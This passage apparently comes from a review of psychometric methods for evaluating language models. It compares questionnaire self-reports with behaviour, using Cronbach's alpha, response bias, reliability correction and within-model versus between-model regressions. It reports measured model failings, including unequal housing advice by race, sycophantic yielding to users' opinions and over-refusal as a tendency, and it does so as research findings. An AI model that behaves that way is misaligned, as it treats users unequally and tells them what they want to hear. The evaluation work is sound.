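The housing score does not have this defect, but a model can only steer white users towards prosperous neighbourhoods if it can identify them. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, had a gap of 0.01, which is almost perfect equality, but it probably has little information about San Antonio's neighbourhoods. It also had the lowest score of all 16 models on the letters and on three of the five moral values. The table compares the smallest and largest models in each of four product lines.

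| Model | Answers kept when options were reversed (sexism inventory) | Housing gap | Letter score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 54% | 0.01 | 1.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 2.37 | 1.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27% | 2.34 | 1.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78% | 2.41 | 1.69 |
| Mistral 7B | 31% | 1.20 | 1.74 |
| Mistral Large 123B | 79% | 2.13 | 1.58 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19% | 0.86 | 1.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 78% | 3.21 | 1.62 |

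In every model family, the larger model answered the questionnaire more consistently and gave more unequal housing advice. Across the 14 models whose size is public, the rank correlation between size and the gap in housing advice is 0.79. According to the earlier version of the paper, larger models within a family also scored lower on the racism questionnaire.

Model size can therefore produce the negative correlation even if a model's answers about race are unrelated to how it treats users. A small model that answers at random scores in the middle of the questionnaire's scale, so it looks more racist than a large model that recognises the statements and rejects them. The small model's housing advice is also closer to random, so it looks fairer. Ren and colleagues similarly found that scores on their safety benchmarks depended on capability, positively for some benchmarks and negatively for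 others.

The 16 models come from only four families, but this is a weaker explanation for the racism result than for the agreement among questionnaires. Developer accounts for 11 per cent of the variance in the housing gap, less than the 20 per cent expected from sorting the models into four groups at random. Models from the same developer are therefore not especially alike on this measure, so using related models reduces precision only slightly. The trend with size also appears within families. The small number of models is still a limitation, because even with 16 independent models a correlation weaker than about −0.5 is not significant. The weaker negative results are therefore compatible with no relation.

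None of this makes the questionnaires a substitute for testing behaviour. A company that used the racism scale to choose among these 16 models would tend to pick one with a large housing gap, whatever the reason for the correlation. Testing whether lowering a particular model's questionnaire score would worsen its housing advice would require altered copies of that model, as with the embeddings. For example, a developer could fine-tune copies to reject racist statements to different degrees and measure each copy's housing advice.

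### Newer comparisons

*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* adjusts for model ancestry, which the study of questionnaires does not. The 2026 paper takes 24 models that developers can use to score answers during training and compares their results on RewardBench, a standard test of such scoring, with several measures of social bias. RewardBench scores had almost no correlation with gender bias (−0.09) or with avoiding stereotypes in general (0.14), but they were associated with bias measures for race and religion. Subtracting each base-model family's average reduced those two correlations to −0.06 and −0.01. Removing only the four Llama 3 models reduced the original correlations to 0.34 and 0.39, which were no longer significant. The associations therefore came largely from differences between families.

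*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) compared three standard tests of gender and occupation bias with three evaluations closer to real use, such as writing English-language exercises. Results on the standard tests did not correlate significantly with results on the realistic evaluations, and the two identified the same model as least biased no more often than chance. Both concerned the same stereotype, so the mismatch that Katô and Miyao found in the embedding study is less likely to explain the lack of correlation here.

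A test that is easy to run can also fail to identify the prompts on which a single model misbehaves. *MIRAGE* (2026), an audit of anti-Muslim bias in six models, scored the same prompts when a model completed a text directly, when it reasoned step by step first, and when it acted as an agent. Averaged over the models, direct-completion scores had a rank correlation across prompts of 0.61 with reasoning scores but only 0.34 with agent scores. Noise in individual prompt scores may account for some of the gap. About 38 per cent of the prompts with a large bias effect in the agent setting had produced violent completions less than a tenth of the time in the direct test.

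## What 25 models say about themselves and how they behave

Jung and colleagues found that chat models' scores on questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality did not match their behaviour. Psychologists wrote those questionnaires for people, so the mismatch could mean either that models' answers about themselves are uninformative or that human traits are the wrong terms for describing models. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) tried to rule out the second explanation with a questionnaire about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests.

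### Five factors

Contreras listed twelve tendencies that earlier research had found to vary between models. For each tendency, he wrote 20 statements, such as "I would rather over-refuse than under-refuse", and five short scenarios, for a total of 300 items. He gave every item to 25 models from 17 developers 30 times, each time in a new conversation. The models rated the 240 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

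He then ran a factor analysis, which finds groups of statements, called factors, whose scores rise and fall together across respondents. His planned rule for choosing the number of factors gave 19, most of them tiny, so he compared solutions with five to nine factors and chose the one with five. Those five factors cover 100 of the 240 statements.

| Factor | A high score means | Statements | Alpha | The score rises when the model |
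|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user and engages | 29 | 0.972 | disagrees |
| Deference | Keeps to the request, withholds judgement | 26 | 0.974 | disagrees |
| Guardedness | Cautious, refuses doubtful requests | 16 | 0.936 | agrees |
| Boldness | Original, confident, opinionated | 10 | 0.930 | agrees |
| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, introductions and offers | 19 | 0.940 | agrees |

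Cronbach's alpha is the usual measure of internal consistency. For k items whose average correlation with one another is r̄, it is

α = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄)

Researchers usually accept a scale with an alpha above 0.7. Because alpha grows with the number of items, a long scale can have a very high alpha even if its items correlate only moderately. The five alphas in the table correspond to average correlations of about 0.45 to 0.59.

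Selecting items also raises alpha. Suppose each of 25 models had an arbitrary but fixed answer to each of 240 statements. An analyst who picked one statement and kept all the others that correlated with it above 0.4 or below −0.4 would keep about 11. If the analyst then reversed the negatively correlated ones, the 12 statements would have an average correlation of about 0.26 and an alpha of about 0.8, although they measure nothing. The correlations in Contreras's factors are about twice as high, so chance and selection are unlikely to explain them entirely.

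### Thirty runs of one model

Contreras used runs 1 to 15 to find the factors and runs 16 to 30 to check them. Each half has 375 rows, 15 for each model. The 15 runs of one model are not independent respondents, so he gave each row a weight of 1/15 so that each model counts once. Every model has the same number of rows, so the weights don't change the correlations between statements, but they reduce the sample size that a significance test should use from 375 to 25. A correlation of 0.10 would be significant at the 5 per cent level with 375 independent respondents, but with 25 the correlation has to reach 0.40.

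The five factors from the two halves were nearly identical, with similarity coefficients of at least 0.957, where 1 means identical. In an appendix, Contreras treats this as evidence that the factors would generalise to a new sample of models. This evidence is weak because both halves contain the same 25 models, so an accidental pattern among them would appear in both. For the same reason, recomputing alpha on the second half, where it barely changed, doesn't remove the effect of item selection.

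A better test is to refit the factors with each developer's models left out in turn. At least 90 of the 100 statements stayed on their original factor whichever developer was left out. But without OpenAI's four models, the similarity coefficient for verbosity fell to 0.611.

Contreras also computed alpha inside each model, with its 30 runs as the data points. Most of these alphas are close to zero and many are negative. He asked every statement in a separate conversation, so a model's answers to two statements in run 7 are unconnected, and the expected correlation between them is zero whatever the model is like. The low alphas therefore can't show that the traits exist between models but not inside any of them. Adding runs would make each model's average more precise, but it wouldn't show how the model's answers vary together.

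### Response bias and reverse-worded items

The last column of the factor table shows that every statement within a factor counts in the same direction, which is a weakness of the questionnaire. A model gets the highest responsiveness score by strongly disagreeing with all 29 statements, and the highest verbosity score by strongly agreeing with all 19. Some statements within a factor contradict each other. A model's responsiveness score rises if it disagrees that it treats instructions as a starting point, and also if it disagrees that it follows them exactly. Its boldness score rises if it claims to state things plainly without qualification, and also if it claims to add reminders that individual situations differ.

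A model that tends to agree with anything would therefore score high on guardedness, boldness and verbosity, and low on responsiveness and deference. The three strongest correlations between factor scores fit this pattern. Responsiveness correlates with deference at 0.43 and with boldness at −0.63, and deference correlates with guardedness at −0.64. The other seven correlations are weak, so a tendency to agree can't be the whole explanation. Contreras concedes that it may inflate internal consistency, but names only boldness and verbosity as scales that lack reversed statements.

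Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, measured the problem in 56 models. They write model i's answer to item j as

x_ij = m + k_j(θ_i − m) + b_i + noise

where m is the middle of the scale, θ_i is the model's trait and b_i is its response bias, a tendency towards one end of the scale whatever the item says. k_j is +1 for an ordinary item and −1 for a reverse-worded one. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is an ordinary item and "I keep my cool" a reversed one. A model's average answer is θ + b on ordinary items and 2m − θ + b on reversed ones. Differences in the trait push the two averages apart, while differences in bias move them together. If ρ is the correlation between the two averages across respondents, the share of the stable differences between respondents that comes from bias is

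(1 + ρ) / 2

On the neuroticism items of a 300-item personality questionnaire, ρ was −0.82 among 20,993 people and +0.68 among the models. Response bias therefore accounted for 9 per cent of the differences between people and 84 per cent of the differences between models. Across five personality traits, it accounted for 9 to 16 per cent of the differences between people and 81 to 90 per cent of those between models.

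The same formula shows what bias does to internal consistency. Let p be the share of reverse-worded items. Once an analyst has reversed the scores on those items, the average correlation between items in a long questionnaire is approximately

r̄ = (σ_θ² + (1 − 2p)² σ_b²) / (σ_θ² + σ_b² + σ_noise²)

where each σ² is the variance of one part of the answer. If no items are reversed, bias raises the correlation as much as the trait does. If half are reversed, the bias cancels out. Meyer and colleagues found this decline across 29 instruments, five measuring personality and 24 measuring attitudes to risk. On instruments with almost no reversed items, the average correlation between items was 0.61 and alpha ran from 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced instruments the average correlation was near zero. The share of reversed items correlated with the average item correlation at −0.95 for models and −0.41 for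 people.

Each data point in that correlation of −0.95 is an instrument, and the same models answered nearly all of them. The 95 per cent interval, −0.98 to −0.90, therefore describes how the result might vary with other instruments, not with other models. Splitting the models into smaller and larger halves hardly changed the correlation. The ten proprietary models were less biased than the open ones, and Contreras's models are mostly large and recent, so bias may affect his data less.

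His own data still contain a clear example, from a standard 44-item personality questionnaire he also gave the 25 models. Extraversion had an alpha of 0.932 on its ordinary items alone and 0.167 with the reversed items included. The other four traits ranged from 0.63 to 0.80 on their full scales, so their answers remained somewhat consistent even with reversed items. An alpha of 0.97 from statements that all count in one direction is therefore weak evidence that a scale measures its named trait.

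Response style can also make scores on different questionnaires correlate. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 human questionnaires to 50 models and reduced each questionnaire to one score per model. A single component accounted for 47.1 per cent of the variance, compared with less than 10 per cent expected from unrelated scores. The median absolute correlation between a questionnaire and the component was 0.73. Two questionnaires that each correlate with the component at 0.73, and share nothing else, would correlate with each other at about 0.53. Jung and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.47 between their questionnaires on sexism and racism, which response style alone could produce.

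Plisiecki and colleagues interpret the component as more than a tendency to say yes. Three psychology students rated properties of 300 of the items without seeing any model's answers. Models that scored high on the component tended to give higher ratings to items about inner life and lower ratings to items that would make the respondent look good. Six rated properties together explained only 22 per cent of the variation in how strongly items correlated with the component.

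Yes-saying may matter more than this suggests. Seven of the ten items with the strongest negative correlations come from one questionnaire, the BIS/BAS scales, where 1 normally means "very true for me" and 4 "very false for me". If the researchers kept that order, models high on the component were agreeing with these items too. But those models also tended to disagree that they usually stay calm, which pure yes-saying would not produce.

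A common developer doesn't explain the component. Its scores ran from −10.34 to 8.05, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 while GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.34.

### Ratings by people and by judge models

To compare the 25 models' self-descriptions with their behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 everyday prompts, four for each factor. One asks for the difference between a crocodile and an alligator, which a model can answer briefly or at length. He collected five responses to each prompt from each model, 2,500 in all. On the online platform Prolific, 151 people gave 906 ratings to 300 of these responses. Three language models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, served as judges. Each rated all 2,500 responses except those from its own provider's models.

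The main test averages everything by model, so each correlation has 25 data points. The last two columns of the table are about the reliability of the human ratings.

| Factor | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges | Reliability of people's ratings | Self-report and people, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.31 | −0.18 |
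| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 | 0.62 | −0.18 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 | | |

People and judges agreed moderately, at 0.51 on average, so the models differ in ways that observers can see. The models' self-reports hardly tracked these differences, with an average correlation with people's ratings of 0.09 (interval −0.07 to 0.18). For example, Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded.

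Verbosity is the exception, with a correlation of 0.40, though its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Much of the correlation depends on GPT-5.4 Nano, which has the lowest verbosity of the 25 models in both self-reports and people's ratings. Contreras's published per-model scores give a slightly lower correlation of 0.35, which drops to about 0.11 without Nano. His own check, which left out one developer at a time, gave a range of 0.20 to 0.47. Self-reported verbosity also hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12).

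On responsiveness, self-report correlated at 0.53 with the judge models' ratings and 0.18 with people's. The difference was significant on its own (p = 0.042) but would not be after correcting for testing five factors. Length, formatting and exclamation marks did not explain the correlation with the judges, which rose to 0.67 after controlling for them. The judges' ratings and the self-reports may reflect the same idea of what a good assistant sounds like, since language models produce both. Validating this questionnaire only against judge models would have given good support for the responsiveness scale.

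Contreras also tested whether a single common trait could explain the pattern. If self-report, people's ratings and judges' ratings have non-negative correlations a, b and c with that trait, then self-report and people's ratings should correlate at ab. The other two correlations should be ac and bc, and their product, abc², can't exceed ab because c is at most 1. The observed value of that product is about 0.31, but self-report and people's ratings correlate at 0.18. The interval for the shortfall includes zero, so a single trait remains possible.

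Another reason for caution about the judges is that the model-by-model judge scores Contreras publishes don't reproduce these results. The correlation with those scores is about 0.24 for self-reported responsiveness and about 0.10 for people's ratings. The published scores or the main results may contain an error, which anyone can check because the data are public.

### Correcting for unreliability

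Noise in two measurements weakens the correlation between them. Spearman worked out by how much in 1904:

r_observed = r_true × √(reliability_x × reliability_y)

The reliability of a score is the share of its variance that is not noise. Contreras estimated it for the human ratings by repeatedly splitting each model's ratings into random halves, averaging each half, and correlating the two sets of averages across the 25 models. Averages of half as many ratings are noisier, so he adjusted the correlation r between halves to 2r/(1 + r).

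For verbosity, the result was 0.31. The questionnaire scores were far more stable, correlating at 0.994 between the two halves of the runs. Even if self-report matched the models' true verbosity perfectly, the observed correlation would be only about √(0.31 × 0.994) = 0.56. Dividing the observed 0.40 by 0.56 gives a corrected correlation of 0.71.

The correction does little for the other four factors. Guardedness has the most reliable human ratings, at 0.62, but its corrected correlation is −0.18. On responsiveness, the correction raises the correlation with people's ratings from 0.18 to 0.26, so noise in those ratings explains only a small part of the gap to the 0.53 correlation with the judges' ratings.

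Correcting a correlation doesn't make it more certain. Dividing the interval for verbosity by 0.56 as well gives a range of −0.32 to 1.25, which extends past 1, the highest possible correlation. The reliability estimate is also uncertain because it comes from the same 25 models.

The correction also depends on what counts as noise. Each model's ratings cover only 7 to 19 different responses, and random halves can contain ratings of the same response. If one of those responses happened to be unusually long, its length would affect both halves and be counted as a real difference between models. Splitting by response would probably give lower reliability and higher corrected correlations. The questionnaire's reliability is 0.994 when only variation between runs counts as noise. Contreras found that models' scores on statements and scenarios about the same tendency were unrelated, with an average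 correlation of −0.07. If differences between formats also counted as noise, the questionnaire would have almost no reliability.

The formula can also identify results that are probably due to chance. On the four prompts aimed at responsiveness, self-report correlated at −0.42 with people's ratings, but the reliability of those ratings was about zero. Ratings that are almost all noise can't correlate reliably with anything, so this result would probably disappear with new ratings.

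### Averages and the ecological fallacy

Every correlation in the table comes from model averages, so a critic could object that inferring anything about single answers from it is an ecological fallacy. The best reply is that averages often correlate more strongly simply because averaging removes noise. People and judges rated the same 300 responses, and when Contreras averaged the ratings by model, their agreement rose from 0.60 to 0.78 for guardedness and from 0.14 to 0.38 for deference.

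If a single answer has reliability R, the average of n answers has reliability

nR / (1 + (n − 1)R)

Suppose two metrics have a true correlation of 0.8 and a single answer has a reliability of 0.3 on each. Single answers will then correlate at 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. Averages of 20 answers have a reliability of 0.90, so they will correlate at about 0.72. The gap between 0.24 and 0.72 would look like a difference between levels of analysis, although the true correlation is the same at both.

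This reply can't explain the change of sign in Robinson's census, because noise can shrink a correlation towards zero but can't reverse its sign, except by chance in a small sample. The reply also assumes that the true scores are related in the same way within models as between them, which is false if, for example, a developer's training raises both scores for all its models.

An evaluator can test the reply by collecting several answers to each prompt, averaging them and correlating the averages across one model's prompts. If noise was the problem, the within-model correlation should rise with the number of answers, and correcting it for within-model reliability should bring it close to the corrected between-model correlation.

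### From 25 averages to 906 ratings and 20 prompts

Contreras also repeated the analysis with single ratings as data points. For verbosity, a difference of one standard deviation in self-report was associated with a difference of 0.08 standard deviations in a rating. The correlation between model averages was 0.40.

The two figures describe the same relation. Each model has only one self-report value, so the within-model part of the formula for a pooled correlation is zero. The pooled correlation is therefore 0.40 times η_y, where η_y² is the share of the variance in ratings that lies between models. This gives 0.08 if that share is about 4 per cent, as a reliability of 0.31 with about 37 ratings per model implies. The other 96 per cent comes from differences between responses, raters and occasions, which a model's self-description can't predict.

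The 906 ratings still contain only 25 different values of self-report, so Contreras used three methods that account for grouping by model. With standard errors clustered by model, the verbosity result had p = 0.011. That is about the same as if all 906 ratings were treated as independent, and this adjustment tends to make p-values too small with as few as 25 groups. A cluster bootstrap over models gave an interval that included zero, and a mixed model with separate terms for models, responses and raters gave p = 0.10. The bootstrap and mixed-model results are more credible and are consistent with the wide interval around the 0.40.

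For each of the 20 prompts, Contreras also correlated the models' self-reported verbosity with people's average ratings of their responses. The 20 correlations averaged 0.22 (p = 0.008 in a test against zero).

He calls these within-prompt correlations and concludes that averaging across prompts had weakened a real signal. But each data point is still a model, so the correlations don't show how any one model's behaviour varies. People rated only 300 responses across 20 prompts, so each prompt has ratings for at most 15 models on average. All 20 correlations also use the same self-report scores, so if the models that call themselves verbose are by chance the verbose ones in this sample, that coincidence will tend to appear in all 20.

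The p-value of 0.008 comes from treating the 20 prompts as a random sample and the models as fixed. It supports the claim that the relation would hold on average for these 25 models with other prompts like these. A claim about other models has to rely on the variation between models, which gives an interval from −0.18 to 0.70.

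## Agreement inside one model: personas and settings as the sample

Contreras's data can't show how self-description and behaviour vary together inside one model. That requires many pairs of scores from the same model, and repeating one prompt, as Contreras did in his 30 runs of each model, doesn't produce useful pairs. Researchers therefore change the text around the test items, for example by describing a character for the model to play, and treat each version of the prompt as a respondent.

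### 1,250 simulated respondents

In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) gave 18 models two questionnaires, one with 300 items and one with 44, on the Big Five personality traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness). They put each item in its own prompt and recorded the answer option the model assigned the highest probability.

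The study placed each item in prompts that combined one of 50 short self-descriptions for the model to match, such as that of someone who works in an animal shelter and likes mushroom ravioli, with one of five ways of introducing the statement and one of five ways of presenting the answer scale. It calls the resulting 50 × 5 × 5 = 1,250 combinations simulated response profiles. The model answered both questionnaires under every profile, so each profile has two extraversion scores, two agreeableness scores and so on. Correlating these pairs across profiles gives a within-model correlation.

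The study measured convergent validity as the correlation between the two questionnaires' scores for the same trait, averaged over the five traits. For discriminant validity, it calculated how far these correlations exceeded those between different traits, ignoring signs, and required an average gap of at least 0.40. The last column of the table is the average same-trait correlation minus the average gap.

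| Model | Same trait | Gap | Different traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B (base) | 0.05 | −0.24 | 0.29 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Llama 2 70B (base) | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
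| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

The two questionnaires had a convergent correlation of 0.80 or more in nine of the 12 models trained to follow instructions. The other three were the smallest in their model families. In the six base models, the correlation ranged from −0.01 to 0.05. Only five of the 18 models reached the required gap, though Llama 2 Chat 70B and GPT-4o mini came very close. Jung and colleagues count eight models with high reliability and validity overall, the same number that the original study rates as good or better.

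The last column gives reason for caution about even the best models. In GPT-4o, scores for different traits correlated at 0.42 on average, although the five traits are only weakly related in people. A cheerful self-description may raise every trait that sounds pleasant and lower neuroticism. Some ways of presenting the answer scale may also push a model towards one end of it on both questionnaires, which would be a method effect. The averages don't show how much of this correlation comes from the 50 characters and how much from the 25 wordings.

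### One subject or a population

Jung and colleagues raise two objections to this design. The results could depend on the particular self-descriptions, and it is unclear whether a language model should count as an individual or a population. On the second point they cite Löhn, Kiehne and colleagues (2024), on the requirements for using human psychological tests on language models, and Sühr and colleagues, who argue in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) that a test that is valid for people need not be valid for models. According to Jung and colleagues, the factor analysis by Sühr and colleagues found factors in the models' answers that did not match those in human data.

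Whether the respondent is the profile or the model affects what the correlation can be compared with. Psychologists validate a questionnaire across people, so if each profile is a separate respondent, a model's 0.90 can be compared with a correlation across 1,250 people. If the model is the respondent, it took the test 1,250 times, and the 0.90 describes how its answers vary together across those occasions. Jung and colleagues treated each of their 17 models as one individual. They left out Cronbach's alpha and factor analysis because both need a sample of individuals, and nobody knows how to build one from language models.

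The main defence of using personas and settings as the sample is that a correlation needs variation, and one model under one prompt provides none worth analysing. Federiakin (2025) notes in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* that a developer can track a single custom model on a benchmark, whereas psychometric models need many respondents. Serapio-García and colleagues limit their claim to some models under specific prompting configurations, including in the peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. In a news item from St John's College, Cambridge, *'Personality test' shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, Serapio-García describes the method as a way to validate an AI evaluation and test how well it predicts behaviour.

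The base models received the same 1,250 profiles and showed no agreement between the two questionnaires, so the prompts alone don't force the questionnaires to correlate. But instruction tuning teaches a model to follow its prompt, including a request to play a character. The high correlations in the tuned models may therefore mostly measure how consistently a model plays a character.

Serapio-García and colleagues also tested whether agreement between questionnaires was only a method effect. They prompted the largest model in each of four families with adjectives for a trait, such as "silent" or "talkative", at nine levels of strength. Each model then wrote social media posts under the same 2,250 prompts that had produced its questionnaire scores, and a separate tool designed to estimate personality from text rated the posts. Questionnaire scores and ratings correlated at 0.67 on average,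 compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people.

This rules out the questionnaire format as the only source of agreement, but the comparison with people favors the models. Both scores followed a prompt that said how strongly to express the trait. Across 11 of the 12 models tested, the requested level had an average rank correlation of at least 0.80 with the questionnaire scores, and for the posts the averages ran from 0.68 to 0.82. Two scores that correlate with the same instruction at 0.9 and 0.75 would correlate with each other at about 0.68, even with no other link between them. The prompts also ranged from extremely low to extremely high levels of the trait. Most groups of people vary less than that, and a wider range raises the correlation.

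The dispute is easier to settle for a particular use than in general. A company that runs one model under several hundred system messages written by its customers has a real population of prompts. To test whether an easily computed score identifies the system messages that cause trouble, it can sample those messages and compute the correlation across the sample. Fifty self-descriptions from a dialogue dataset come from a different population, so a high correlation across them may not hold for the customers' messages. If the company uses one fixed system message, it has no population of characters to sample, and a correlation across invented characters is weak evidence about its product.

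Personas may also change questionnaire scores more than they change other behaviour. *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics* (2026) uses personas to make answers as varied as possible. It cites earlier findings that personas explain a sizeable share of the variation in survey answers but have only a limited effect on how models label other people's texts. An evaluator who relies on personas to link a questionnaire to behaviour could find that only the questionnaire scores change.

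### Eleven models under 54 conditions

*The Personality Illusion* (2025), by Pengrui Han, Rafal Kocielnik and others, reported that models' personality scores were coherent but failed to predict their choices. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), Kocielnik, Han and colleagues suspected that broad traits were the wrong predictor, because in people, too, the correlation between a trait and a specific behaviour rarely exceeds 0.20.

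They replaced traits with the Theory of Planned Behaviour, which psychologists use to predict a specific action. A respondent rates their attitude to the action, the social pressure they feel to do it, their control over it and their intention to do it. In people, intention correlates with behaviour at about 0.47.

Their four tasks covered risk-taking, sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias. They wrote two policies for each task, and each questionnaire asked about one of them. For example, before a game in which some cards carry penalties, a model rated either its intention to turn over cards carefully or its intention to seek gains. It then played the game, and the researchers scored how well its behaviour matched the policy in the questionnaire. The prompt did not include an instruction to act consistently with the ratings.

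To get variation within a model, they combined three system messages (one of them empty), three temperatures and three random seeds. Running these 27 settings under each of the two policies gives 54 data points per model and task. The table gives the average within-model correlation between intention and behaviour, except for honesty, where it uses attitude.

| Task | Two policies | Behaviour | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
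|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Avoid losses, or seek gains | Cards turned over | +0.22 | +0.12 |
| Sycophancy | Judge independently, or defer when uncertain | Changing an answer to a moral dilemma after hearing a conflicting opinion | +0.47 | −0.07 |
| Honesty | Calibrate confidence, or keep it stable | Accuracy of stated confidence, and its change on review | +0.67 | +0.53 |
| Implicit bias | Categorise without bias, or by quick intuition | Word associations that fit stereotypes | −0.59 | −0.66 |

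With questionnaire and task in one conversation, the average correlation over all models, tasks and ratings was +0.25, or +0.40 without implicit bias. Kocielnik and colleagues say that the second figure matches the human benchmark. But the human benchmark describes differences between people, while their figure describes how one model changes across settings and policies. Kurz's example of the typists shows why the two can even have opposite signs.

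The average correlation varied widely between models, from +0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and +0.72 for Qwen 235B to −0.11 for Phi-4 and −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On honesty, the two Claude models had correlations of +0.97 and −0.73, so two evaluators who each tested a different one would have reached opposite conclusions.

### Questionnaire and task in separate conversations

If a model rates its intention to judge independently just before the task, those ratings stay in its context and may act as a weak instruction. Kocielnik and colleagues tested this by running the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations with the same settings. Separate conversations are also closer to how a company would use a questionnaire to predict behaviour.

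The correlation disappeared for sycophancy but mostly remained for honesty. Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, still had an average clearly above zero. Qwen 235B dropped from +0.72 to −0.14.

The questionnaire ratings were fairly stable. For sycophancy, ratings from the two set-ups correlated at 0.59 across matched settings, but the behaviour correlated at −0.02, and in three models at about −0.9. Models almost never gave way to the conflicting opinion after a questionnaire about judging independently, but they did so 43 per cent of the time after one about deferring when uncertain and 55 per cent of the time with no questionnaire. A safety audit that put both parts in one conversation would therefore have underestimated how sycophantic these models normally are.

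Even a questionnaire that mentions no policy changed the models' behaviour. After the 44 Big Five items, models gave way 17 per cent of the time and turned over an average of 13.2 cards, compared with 8.9 cards without a questionnaire. Kocielnik and colleagues recommend running any probe meant to predict behaviour in deployment in a separate conversation.

The researchers also repeated the experiment with 30 personas in place of the 27 settings. They chose the personas from a large public collection to be as different from each other as possible, including a former Olympic discus thrower and a bus driver who dislikes gossipy politicians. Ratings were more reproducible with personas. Attitude ratings from the two set-ups correlated at 0.76 across personas and 0.62 across settings, and Big Five openness ratings correlated at 0.61 and 0.01.

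Behaviour in separate conversations did not follow this pattern. None of the nine models without a positive correlation gained one, and the average honesty correlation fell from 0.53 to 0.38. The result therefore depended on how the researchers made their sample, as Jung and colleagues suspected of persona samples. The change was concentrated in a few models. Three had honesty correlations of 0.86 to 0.97 with the settings and 0.64 to 0.79 with the personas, while seven others stayed low with both.

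Some studies, including the one by Serapio-García and colleagues, link a questionnaire to generated text only through a shared persona. Kocielnik and colleagues accept the resulting correlations as real for properties that hardly depend on the conversation, but conclude that for a property like sycophancy, agreement in one context may not carry over to another.

### One regression with two slopes

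To compare what happens inside models with what happens between them, Kocielnik and colleagues used a regression that the economist Yair Mundlak proposed in 1978. Let x be a model's questionnaire score in one condition, x̄ that model's average over all its conditions, and y its behaviour score. The regression is

y = β_0 + β_W (x − x̄) + β_B x̄ + error

The first slope, β_W, is the within-model slope. It uses only the difference between a score and the model's own average, so lasting differences between models can't affect it. The second, β_B, is the between-model slope, which shows whether models with higher average questionnaire scores also have higher average behaviour scores. In the invented table of three models and three prompts, β_W is −1 and β_B is +1. An ordinary regression on x would give a single slope of 0.8 and hide the fact that the two slopes have opposite signs.

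The decomposition formula for the pooled correlation separates the same two relations, but with the regression, an evaluator can also add control variables and get a standard error for each slope. Kocielnik and colleagues clustered the standard errors by model, as Contreras did. The table shows slopes from questionnaires and tasks given in the same conversation.

| Task and questionnaire score | Sample | Within models | Between models |
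|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, social pressure | 27 settings | +0.17 | +0.38 |
| Sycophancy, social pressure | 30 personas | +0.05 (p = 0.89) | +0.39 (p = 0.007) |
| Sycophancy, intention | 27 settings | +0.53 | +0.16 |
| Implicit bias, intention | 27 settings | −0.63 | −0.03 |
| Implicit bias, intention | 30 personas | −0.60 | +0.03 |
| Risk-taking, neuroticism | 27 settings | −0.05 | +0.63 |

Results between models and within one model differ most clearly for sycophancy under personas. Models that gave higher ratings for social pressure to follow a policy acted more in line with it, but when a persona or a change of policy raised one model's rating, its behaviour did not change to match. A company could not use this rating to identify the system messages under which its model behaves sycophantically, even if the rating helped it choose between models.

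For sycophancy, the answer also depends on which part of the questionnaire the evaluator uses. The intention ratings show the reverse pattern, with a larger slope within models than between them, but this evidence is also weak because the 95 per cent interval for the within-model slope is 0.09 to 0.98.

Neuroticism is unrelated to risk-taking within models but fairly strongly related to it between them. The table reverses the sign, so a positive slope means more neurotic models took fewer risks, as psychologists would expect. However, the Big Five traits did not reliably relate to behavior in the expected direction. Between models, higher openness went with more implicit bias, whereas the researchers expected less.

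Kocielnik and colleagues standardised both scores over all the data, so the between-model slope, β_B, is measured in units of the total variation and is not a correlation. If the models' average behaviour scores are nearly identical, β_B will be close to zero even if the differences between them correlate perfectly with the questionnaire averages. This matters for implicit bias.

### Why the implicit bias slopes differ

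Kocielnik and colleagues interpret the negative within-model slope for implicit bias as a sign of compensatory effort, in which people who try hard to suppress a bias show more of it. In their account, a model that reports a stronger intention to categorise without bias gives more stereotyped answers.

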